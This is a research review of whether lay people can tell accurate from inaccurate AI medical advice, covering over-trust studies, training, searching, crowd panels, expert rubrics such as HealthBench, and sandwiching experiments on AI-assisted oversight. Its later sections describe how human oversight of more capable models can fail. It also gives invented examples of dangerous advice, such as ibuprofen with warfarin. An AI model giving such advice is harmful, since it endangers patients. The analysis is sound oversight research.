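Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions and physicians' replies from HealthTap, an online health service. They put the questions to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and asked four physicians to check its answers. Each physician marked an answer "yes" if everything in it was accurate, "maybe" if something in it was debatable or depended on the situation, and "no" if it contained an error. From these marks, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

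In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers were drawn at random from a pool of 30 of each kind.

| Lay rating | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
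| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants scored the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones on every question, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With only 30 answers of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

If the percentages in the first row are right, participants objected to 13% of low-accuracy answers (the sensitivity) and 5% of other answers (a specificity of 95%). An objection would therefore multiply the odds that an answer was low-accuracy by 2.6 (0.13 / 0.05). But if only 5% of all answers were low-accuracy, about 12% of objections would be right.

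The trust scores were no better, with accurate answers scoring about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than inaccurate ones. The bell-curve calculation used for the depression websites gives about a 56% chance that a person's trust ratings would favour the accurate answer in a pair with one of each, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two things limit what we can conclude from this. "Is this a valid response?" is a vague question, and someone could reasonably say yes to an answer that addressed the topic but got a detail wrong. The low-accuracy group could also include answers in which no physician had found anything false, because three marks of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer there.

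MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a later summary of the work, claims more than the data support. It describes a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice", but the physicians rated how accurate, complete and definite each answer was, not how harmful. It also mentions people seeking unnecessary medical attention, but participants' stated intention to seek care did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

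One of the questions shows why the task is hard. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A lay reader would have no reason to doubt GPT-3's answer, and the hedge makes it sound careful.

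### Asking directly about accuracy

The best evidence in favour of lay judgement comes from Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, ten with accurate advice and five with inaccurate advice. Participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I think the advice is accurate". For the five inaccurate pieces of advice, they answered as follows:

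| Complaint | Rejected the advice as inaccurate | Neutral | Accepted it as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

Across all five, participants rejected the inaccurate advice 58% of the time and the accurate advice only 14% of the time, so a rejection multiplied the odds of inaccuracy by about 4.3. This shows a real ability to tell the two apart, much better than the GPT-3 experiment would suggest. But more than a third of people still believed bad advice about a headache that affects their eyesight. And if only 5% of answers were inaccurate, only about 18% of rejections would be right.

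The test was easier than real life. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write deliberately inaccurate advice, and its errors may be more obvious than those chatbots make by accident. The complaints were also common, so many participants will have had heartburn or looked after a feverish child.

The layout may have helped even more. Each participant saw three exchanges about each complaint in a fixed order, with the inaccurate one always second, and could go back and change their answers. Anyone who noticed that the second exchange contradicted the other two could find the error without knowing any medicine, but a patient who sees only one answer can't make that comparison.

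The reference standard was weak too. Denecke and Gabarron decided for themselves which advice was accurate, and no clinician checked it.

Age, confidence in understanding health information and earlier use of chatbots for medical advice were not significantly associated with trust. These factors could still affect how well people judge advice, because the analysis concerned people's average trust. A well-informed reader who trusts good advice more and bad advice less could have the same average as someone who trusts everything moderately.

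### Trust in newer chatbots

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ten lay people and five physicians rated answers from three chatbots, all much better models than GPT-3. Each chatbot answered the same 30 posts from a medical forum, giving 90 answers in total, and the raters did not know which chatbot had written each answer. All scores in the table are averages out of 5.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
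|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Correlation between lay trust and physicians' accuracy scores | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

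Lay people ranked the chatbots in the same order on trust as physicians did on accuracy, but the gap between the best and worst chatbot was 0.15 points for lay people and 0.54 for physicians. Lay people's ratings differed much more between chatbots when they judged whether the advice gave them steps to take. So they noticed differences between the chatbots, but those differences barely affected their trust ratings.

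Nobody asked them about accuracy. The survey defined trustworthiness as whether an answer sounds "reliable and believable", and a false answer can sound both.

The correlations in the last row cover the 30 answers from each chatbot. Lay people's trust in an answer barely correlated with its accuracy for ChatGPT and Claude, but correlated moderately for Gemini. This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini's errors are easier to see, because with only 30 answers per chatbot, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The interval around 0.47 runs from about 0.13 to 0.71, and the interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.33 to 0.39.

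The raw correlations also understate how well lay people did, because both sets of ratings were noisy. The physicians' average scores had a reliability of 0.49 and the lay people's 0.50. Even if both groups had been measuring the same thing, their averages would have correlated at only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49. Gemini's correlation of 0.47 is close to that limit. The mean of the three correlations is 0.21, which becomes about 0.42 after correcting for the noise. The correction is rough, because the paper gives one reliability figure for each group rather than one for each question, but it suggests that lay trust correlates weakly to moderately with accuracy.

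These were not typical patients, either. Their average age was about 25, and all of them had a degree or were studying for one.

Lay people sometimes trust every answer they get. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (Maida, Mori and colleagues, 2025), ten Italians aged 50 to 69 each asked GPT-4o four questions. They called all 40 answers trustworthy. Five specialists rated the answers' accuracy at 4.1 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so some of their scores must have been 3 or lower. The answers may have deserved trust overall, but the lay ratings can't be used to identify the weaker ones because they were all the same.

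### Potentially harmful advice

Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, tested whether patients noticed dangerous advice. They gave GPT-4 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public. Sixty-four patients scored the answers for empathy and helpfulness. Three physicians from the relevant specialty did the same, and also rated correctness and flagged potentially harmful advice.

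The physicians flagged 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers. They rated these answers 3.84 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 4.62 for the others, and also rated them less useful. Patients found the flagged answers just as useful and empathetic as the rest. Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming and note that finding the problems took specialist knowledge. In one case, the reader would have had to know that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

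The three physicians didn't agree on which answers were harmful, though. Of the 16 flagged answers, 15 had a flag from only one physician and the other had flags from two. That makes 17 flags in 300 judgements. If each physician had flagged answers at random at that rate, the result would have been almost the same, with about 15 answers getting one flag and about one getting two.

The numbers are small, and a single specialist may have seen a danger the other two missed. But for nearly all of these answers, two of the three specialists also didn't flag what the patients failed to notice. The drop in the physicians' correctness scores is not independent confirmation, because the physician who flagged an answer also scored it. If that physician took off 2.3 points and the other two took off none, the average would fall by about 0.78, the drop the study found.

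### Preferring an answer and guessing its author

Patients in the same study rated GPT-4's answers as more useful than those of the website's specialists, with averages of 4.04 and 2.98. The physicians who checked the answers also rated GPT-4's as more correct, at 4.51 against 3.55. Patients therefore favoured the more accurate source overall, but they did not react to the answers that physicians had flagged, so their preference was no use for catching individual errors.

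In an earlier study, patients also preferred a chatbot's answers more often than specialists did. The Medical Republic's *Rheuma patients fail to spot the bot* describes how the rheumatologist Carrie Ye and her colleagues put 30 patient questions to Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Seventeen patients each compared ten of its answers with rheumatologists' answers, and preferred the chatbot's 45% of the time. Four rheumatologists compared all 30 pairs and preferred the chatbot's 15% of the time. They rated the chatbot's answers 6.48 out of 10 for accuracy and the doctors' answers 9.08. These accuracy scores were unrelated to the patients' preferences or to the patients' ratings of readability and comprehensiveness.

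Ye's team published the comparison in March 2024, according to The Rheumatologist, and chatbots have improved a lot since. But the result is still useful evidence about patients. Specialists saw a large difference in accuracy between the answers, yet it hardly affected which ones patients liked.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, asked patients about accuracy directly. They took 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease from a Chinese book for patients and compared the book's answers with GPT-3.5's. Three specialists and three patients rated both sets of answers without knowing the source of each. The two groups together chose GPT-3.5's answers 48.4% of the time, but the specialists scored the book higher on accuracy, while the patients scored GPT-3.5 higher.

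The evidence is stronger for the patients' side of that split. The chance of seeing a difference as large as theirs if none really existed (the p-value) was below 0.001, compared with 0.02 for the specialists. Yan and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran and treated a p-value of 0.03 elsewhere in the study as not significant, so the specialists' result may not have been significant either. The researchers also did not check the answers against a guideline. The specialists were probably better judges than the patients, but they had co-authored the study and were rating their colleagues' work, and two of the six raters admitted that they had begun to recognise the two styles.

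Patients and specialists can also agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) had patients and rheumatologists rank answers to 80 questions from three chatbots and Google's AI summaries. Patients put Gemini 2.5 Pro first 59% of the time and rheumatologists 63% of the time, and both groups most often put Google last. But the rheumatologists considered all four systems medically sound. The systems differed in how empathetic and easy to follow they were, and in the raters' overall impressions. Google also came last automatically on the eight questions for which it produced no summary. The agreement is therefore little evidence of whether patients would have noticed a wrong answer, and the study did not ask patients to rate correctness.

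Lay people are also poor at guessing whether a doctor or an AI wrote an answer. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 98 people correctly identified the source of doctors' answers 50% of the time, high-accuracy AI answers 53% of the time, and low-accuracy AI answers 50% of the time. They did no better than chance, yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The patients in Ye's study guessed correctly 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the rheumatologists.

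Failing to recognise a chatbot's style is fairly harmless in itself. It would matter if chatbots were much less accurate than doctors, because knowing who wrote an answer would then help people judge its accuracy. For the German questions, assuming that the chatbot answers were less accurate would have misled them.

### What makes an answer seem trustworthy

If lay people can't check whether an answer is medically correct, they must be judging it by something else, perhaps its length. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' and that patients often appreciate the extra detail. In the bowel disease study, scores for accuracy and completeness were correlated, at 0.76 for GPT-3.5's answers and 0.79 for the book's. Yan and colleagues call this "more words, more reason". Fuller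 answers may really be more accurate, so the correlation doesn't prove that detail misled anyone.

Lay people like AI answers even when they are short, so length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3's answers averaged slightly fewer words than those of the doctors on HealthTap, but participants still rated GPT-3's higher. Bing Chat's answers averaged 69 words and the rheumatologists' averaged 99, yet patients chose Bing Chat's nearly half the time.

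Fluency fits the HealthTap results better. Participants said the AI answers were easier to understand than the doctors', with average ratings of 4.58 for the accurate AI answers, 4.48 for the inaccurate ones and 3.97 for the doctors' answers. They ranked validity and trust in the same order. A standard readability formula showed no significant difference, but such formulas count syllables and words and don't account for typos. One doctor's advice to a football player about taping his fingers included "iif", "gt" and "circulaiton". A reader could easily take these errors as a sign that the doctor was careless about the medicine too.

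Even so, people don't always trust clearer answers more. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, lay people found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand but trusted them slightly less than the other two chatbots'. Judging ChatGPT's answers by clarity could have misled them, because the more accurate ones tended to be harder to follow (a correlation of −0.37).

The evidence here that a confident tone misleads people is thin, although it is the cue most often blamed. Denecke and Gabarron included confident and tentative answers and found that tone had little influence, but participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice. Tone may matter little, or the tentative answers may not have been tentative enough to test its effect.

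The evidence that empathy affects lay ratings is mostly indirect. Patients in Armbruster's study rated GPT-4 far above the website's specialists for both empathy (4.18 against 2.70) and usefulness. The empathy may have made GPT-4's answers seem more useful, but the two sets of answers differed in many other ways. The bowel disease study is inconclusive because its text describes the doctors' answers as more empathetic, while its overall averages slightly favour GPT-3.5.

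Lay people do seem to respond to whether an answer is logically consistent, and they are right to, since a contradiction is a real fault. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, their trust correlated with the physicians' scores for logical consistency at 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for Claude. However, judging consistency doesn't help them catch an error in a coherent answer, such as advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin.

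The features in all of this evidence occurred together, so it can't show which of them caused the trust. Shekar and colleagues tested one cue, the stated source of an answer, by assigning it at random. They told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of the actual source. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trust with the doctor label and 4.10 with either of the others. The label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. People evidently trust doctors more than AI, but 95% or 96% of them called the high-accuracy answers valid under every label.

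### How far to trust the clinicians

Labels can also sway physicians, whose ratings serve as the reference standard. Shekar and colleagues had three of their four physicians rate labeled answers from HealthTap doctors and GPT-3. These physicians rated the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without labels and found no significant difference. Some of this may be because the first group included stricter raters, but general strictness would have lowered the doctors' scores too.

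This affects the main result of that study. The physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy knew that an AI had written all of them. If they marked some sound answers down for that reason, the low-accuracy group contained answers that lay people were right to trust, and the experiment understated how well lay people can judge accuracy.

Removing the labels doesn't always solve the problem, because doctors often recognise a chatbot's style. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked three raters to compare GPT-3.5's unlabelled answers to 70 real queries with those of physicians at a German drug information centre. The raters identified the chatbot's answers at least 69 times out of 70. Length may have been one clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77.

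All three raters in this study, described as "beginner", "advanced" and "expert", found more factual errors in the chatbot's answers than in the physicians'. This suggests that inexperienced raters may be able to recognize differences in accuracy.

| Rater | Chatbot answers with a factual error | Physicians' answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year of experience) | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
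| Advanced (4 years) | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert (23 years) | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

But the "beginner" was a hospital doctor in internal medicine and toxicology, and all three raters co-wrote the paper. Most patients would not recognize the errors. In one answer, GPT-3.5 described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. In another, it described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The study shows that a junior doctor can catch many of a weak chatbot's errors, but it included no raters without medical training.

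It does show that preferring one answer to another is very different from finding errors in it, even for doctors. The three raters almost always preferred the physician's answer, and their agreement was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Their agreement on which answers contained factual errors was only 0.49. If the expert was right about all 39 chatbot answers he faulted, the beginner missed at least seven of them and the doctor with four years' experience missed at least 16.

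Other panels agreed even less. In Kremer and colleagues' study, the reliability of a single rheumatologist's ratings was 0.11, and that of a single patient's ranged from 0.07 to 0.20. The panel figures in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* imply a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician and 0.09 for one lay person. These figures are low partly because most of the answers were good. Even so, when a study uses only one or two clinicians as its reference standard, we can't be very confident about which answers a lay person misjudged.

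## Do training, searching, larger panels or expert checklists make lay ratings more accurate?

Lay people miss many errors in medical answers when they see only the text. Researchers have tried to help with four methods that don't require AI: teaching people to appraise health claims, having them look things up, combining many people's ratings, and giving them a checklist written by clinicians.

### Training

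Training gives people general rules they can apply to claims they have never seen. The largest trials come from Informed Health Choices, a project that teaches ideas such as "personal experience alone doesn't show that a treatment works". *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined trials in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Teachers in half of the schools attended a workshop and then gave ten 40-minute lessons. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020), research assistants visited Ugandan parents every week and played them two episodes of a podcast that taught similar ideas. Students and parents both took a test of 18 multiple-choice questions.

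| Share who passed the test | Just after: trained | Just after: untrained | A year later: trained | A year later: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School students | 58.1% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 28.7% |
| Parents | 70.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 39.5% |

Both groups learned a lot, but most of the parents' advantage had gone within a year. The students kept more of theirs.

To test whether the training helped in daily life, Chesire and colleagues also asked some students to recall a health claim from the past week and assess it. Among those who could identify a claim and what it was based on, 61.6% of trained students judged its reliability correctly, compared with 41.8% of untrained students. Across all students who took part in this exercise, training nearly doubled the share who reached a correct judgement, from about 12% without it to about 23% with it.

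About half of the teachers saw students relying, at least sometimes, on the false claims that the lessons had used as examples.

These students learned to ask what a claim is based on, such as a neighbour's story or a fair comparison between treatments. That skill is less useful when a chatbot states that ibuprofen is safe without giving any evidence. A well-trained student could rightly say that the answer gives her no reason to believe it, but she would have to say the same about a correct answer that also gave no evidence.

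Shorter training can make people doubt accurate information as well as inaccurate information. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate* (Lyons, King and Kaphingst, 2024), some of the 1,200 American participants saw tips for spotting cancer news that is biased, overblown, amateur, promotional or too early to be useful, and then everyone rated headlines. The tips lowered endorsement of inaccurate headlines by 5.6% and of accurate ones by 7.6%, so people got no better at telling the two apart. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found a similar side effect in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

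*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that the extra scepticism may partly come from how researchers design their experiments. For instance, people may become suspicious if a study shows them mostly false items. That explanation doesn't fit the cancer study, in which everyone saw 12 accurate headlines and six inaccurate ones. The statement also cites a meta-analysis in which training that warns people about misinformation in advance ("inoculation") did improve discernment overall.

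Making raters more suspicious of all advice does the most harm when errors are rare. If training had made Denecke and Gabarron's participants six percentage points more likely to reject any advice, accurate or not, they would have caught more errors. But with 5% of answers inaccurate, the share of their rejections that were correct would have fallen from 18% to 14%.

None of the three trials described in detail here taught people to use an instrument, so they don't show whether training would increase patients' low agreement on DISCERN.

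### Searching

Searching can give lay readers knowledge they lack. If the man on warfarin searched for "ibuprofen and warfarin", he would probably need only seconds to find a warning about bleeding. But nothing in the chatbot's answer prompts him to run that search.

People have long checked health information less than they could. Burkell (2004), in *Health Information Seals of Approval*, cites surveys in which fewer than a third of people consulted four or more websites about a health issue. She also asked 61 students to rate 28 features of health websites. They rated accuracy as the most important, but felt most confident judging whether a site was free, easy to navigate and correctly spelled.

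Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested something close to a determined search. They selected 834 passages from chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Earlier reviewers had disagreed about nearly all of them. Fact-checkers, recruited for their checking skills rather than medical expertise, looked for published evidence on each passage, and medical experts judged the same passages.

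The fact-checkers found an error in 79% of the passages that the experts faulted and in 58% of the passages that the experts accepted. When the fact-checkers found an error, the odds that the experts had faulted the passage were therefore only about 1.4 times the odds for passages overall.

This result probably understates how much searching can help. The passages were unusually contentious, and when two medical experts judged the same passage, they disagreed 19% of the time, so some of the fact-checkers' apparent mistakes may have been the experts' own. Still, even with their skills and instructions to find evidence, the fact-checkers did not reliably match expert judgement.

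Searching can also mislead people, and the first thing many searchers now see is another AI answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and an AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points on scoring criteria that physicians had written for each question. Much of the shortfall came from omissions, since the overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

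Following the links would not solve this. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well it matched its sources. Overviews also lacked citations more often for risky questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

Searching is less useful for checking an AI answer when the results come from the same source as the answer. Google's AI overviews use its Gemini model, so someone who checks Gemini's answer by searching Google may see the same mistake twice and take it as confirmation. Similarly, people may check a claim only against sources they already trust, according to *Social Media Use and Health*.

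Agnoli and colleagues found that searching would expose people to bad advice, but they did not measure what people would believe after reading it. The study therefore does not show how often searching changes a correct judgement into a wrong one.

### Larger panels

Averaging many people's ratings cancels out their individual quirks, as the calculation for the DISCERN raters showed. It works well if most people have at least some relevant knowledge, and for news headlines they do. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true headlines as 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false ones, and they were more prone to doubt true headlines than to believe false ones. Pfänder and Altay conclude that the results support using crowds to check facts.

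Medical advice is harder to judge than news headlines. False news is often sensational or surprising, which gives readers a clue, but a wrong dose looks much like a right one. Advice such as "take ibuprofen for your knee" may also be good for one person and dangerous for another, whereas a headline's claim is true or false for everyone. In Shekar and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, people's trust in accurate and inaccurate answers differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

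Even so, a panel can do much better than its members if it uses the right rule. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, only 42% of participants rejected two especially hard pieces of inaccurate advice, so a majority vote would have accepted both. But participants rejected accurate advice just 14% of the time, so a rule that flagged unusually high rejection rates could have caught both.

Suppose a panel of 20 people flags an answer whenever at least six of them reject it. If each person independently has a 42% chance of rejecting a bad answer and a 14% chance of rejecting a good one, the panel will flag about 91% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. If 5% of all answers are bad, about half of the panel's flags would be right, compared with roughly one in seven of a single member's rejections.

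This experiment is a favourable case. Some good answers would attract more objections than others, and the experiment's layout made contradictions easy to spot. A larger panel won't be more accurate if its members rate bad answers as highly as good ones, as patients in Armbruster and colleagues' study did with potentially harmful advice.

Adding raters to a panel also brings diminishing returns. In the earlier example of DISCERN raters swayed partly by polished writing, doubling the panel from 14 to 28 would raise its correlation with accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.67. The point at which gains level off depends on how much of their error the raters share, so a panel size that works for headlines may not work for medical advice.

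Cecil and Freedman's study shows why a minority's objections matter. Before the fact-checkers were involved, medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked errors in the answers. A typical annotator caught about 21% of the errors in the reference labels, which drew on the medical experts' decisions, but 87% of annotators' objections were right by the same standard. Waiting for consensus would have missed most of the errors, because reviewers unanimously found an error in only six of the 1,741 passages that several people had reviewed.

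These annotators knew more about medicine or AI than most patients do, and some of the errors they missed were minor. Lay people might do worse, and more of their objections might be mistaken. It would still make sense to send an answer to a clinician when a few people object, rather than just averaging their objections in with the other ratings.

The annotators also gave each answer an overall accuracy rating. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible rating contained at least one passage with an error. People seem to overlook specific mistakes when they judge an answer as a whole, which is a reason to ask them narrower questions.

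### Expert checklists

A rubric is a list of criteria written for one question. Clinicians write it in advance, and someone else can then check whether an answer meets each criterion.

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known example. According to *Medmarks* (2026), its conversations have 48,562 different criteria in total. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned.

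Here is an invented rubric for the man who takes warfarin and asks about his sore knee:

| Criterion | Points | Does the ibuprofen answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | +10 | No |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +6 | No |
| Explains the advice in plain words | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends taking ibuprofen | −9 | Yes |

The answer gets 4 − 9 = −5 points out of a possible 20, or −25%. A lay evaluator who had never heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin could work this out, because the physician has already made the medical judgement and she only has to check whether the answer says the combination is dangerous. The rubric also lists what the answer should include, so she can spot omissions.

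Expert checklists only work if the criteria are clear. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians limited each criterion to one behaviour and linked medical claims to published evidence. They also distinguished phrases such as "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of", which a lay reader might treat as equivalent.

Checklists differ in length and scoring. HealthBench has about 11 criteria per conversation, while *ClinConsensus* uses 30 per case. HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 questions from clinicians, adjusts its scores for answer length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, applies the same 23 criteria to every question and rescales raw scores from a range of −58 to 92 to a range of 0% to 100%. An answer whose points and penalties cancel out would score 39% on WHBench but 0%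 on HealthBench, so percentages from different tests aren't comparable.

The weights are partly a matter of opinion. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians assigned points without a transparent rationale for ranking one item above another. In the invented rubric, reducing the penalty for recommending ibuprofen from 9 points to 3 would make the score positive, although the advice would be just as dangerous.

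### Lay people as checkers

HealthBench normally uses an AI model to do the checking, and the evidence on lay checkers is thin and indirect. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studied AI answers to questions about medical images. One author, who was not a medical expert, compared 200 answers with the known correct ones and agreed with an automated judge 96.5% of the time. This suggests that checking is easy when the correct answer is short and known, but there was only one lay checker, and no clinician reviewed the verdicts.

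An example from outside medicine is less encouraging. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a non-expert applied other people's criteria to pictures of objects used by blind people. Agreement with the criteria's author was 0.88 for a braille notetaker but 0.64 for a guide cane. The non-expert sometimes took the wording more literally than its author intended.

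Other researchers have instead asked lay people and clinicians different questions. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), members of the public judged qualities such as whether an answer was relevant and easy to understand, while clinicians used their own rubric. This approach asks lay people about what they are better able to judge, but it doesn't test whether they can apply a physician's criteria.

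Lay checkers shouldn't have to be perfect, because physicians aren't. Agnoli and colleagues report that physicians' agreement with one another on HealthBench criteria was 0.681, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5 at best. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians graded the same 78 cases, and their scores differed by an average of 0.235 per case, where full marks is 1.

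Some of that disagreement probably arises because not all criteria can be checked by reading alone. One of HealthBench's general criteria is that the answer contains no factual errors. A lay checker could apply it only with the medical knowledge that the rubric was supposed to supply.

### Errors that the checklist doesn't mention

But specific criteria cover only the problems their writers foresaw. Suppose a chatbot correctly warns the man about ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but tells him to take 4 grams every four hours, when 4 grams is the usual maximum for a whole day. The answer would earn full marks on the invented rubric, so a lay checker could complete every item correctly and still approve advice that might cause liver failure.

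In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took AI answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar tests, and used another model to insert one clinical error into each answer. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and false reassurance about urgent symptoms. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

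Most often, the original answer and the damaged one got the same score. If a tie counts as half a success, HealthBench's rubrics scored the original higher about 60% of the time, and HealthBench Professional's did little better than chance. Errors in doses and numerical thresholds, such as a blood pressure target, were among the hardest to catch, although clinicians agreed that they mattered.

An AI model did the grading, so the model, rather than the rubrics, may have caused some of the misses. But two other models also produced mostly ties, and a human checker would be using the same incomplete criteria. The inserted errors may also differ from the ones chatbots make, and Farrow and colleagues had not verified that the original answers were error-free. The results are better evidence that rubrics can miss errors than of how often this matters in practice.

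Adding criteria helps only if they cover the right facts. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each kind of error, the grader detected 62% of the treatment errors, but it also dismissed some real studies as fabricated. A broad criterion such as "Contains no dosage errors" covers every drug, but lay people can't check it by reading the answer. They can easily check whether an answer "States that the maximum is 4 grams a day", but only if someone has thought to include that criterion.

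Rubrics also don't always save clinicians time. A physician could probably check a single answer faster than write 11 criteria for it. Rubrics save time when many answers to the same question need grading, as when a company compares several versions of a chatbot. A patient who asks a new question has no rubric to use.

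## Can AI assistance help lay people judge medical answers?

A chatbot can critique a medical answer or list points to check within seconds, even for a new question. Clinicians can't write checklists that quickly. But the critique may also be wrong, so the lay reader has to judge both the critique and the answer.

### Sandwiching

Researchers study this kind of help with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task that a model does better than the non-experts taking part but worse than experts. As in Cotra's question about non-clinicians and medical advice, the non-experts have only the model to help them, and experts only mark the final result. If the result is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, because people will eventually need it for questions that no expert can mark.

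Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and participants had only five minutes for each question and its story of about 5,000 words.

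| | Exam questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model beat both the people and the model alone. That looks like successful oversight, but a much simpler strategy could explain the exam result. The questions had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%. Suppose they copied the model whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, its overall score with plain prompting. Their accuracy would be

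0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what the participants achieved. Nobody following this strategy has to notice a single error by the model.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found signs of this bias. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had a longer conversation with the model than when they asked it once or not at all. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this isn't conclusive. But the strategy wouldn't help the man on warfarin, who doesn't know the answer and needs to find out whether the chatbot's answer is right.

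The model also made people too confident. Their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote had the maximum confidence on the scale (99%), it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also told participants the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when people oversee a model on questions without known answers.

### Experiments that included medical questions

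Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions about medicine or surgery, two areas of law, and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two answer options, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time.

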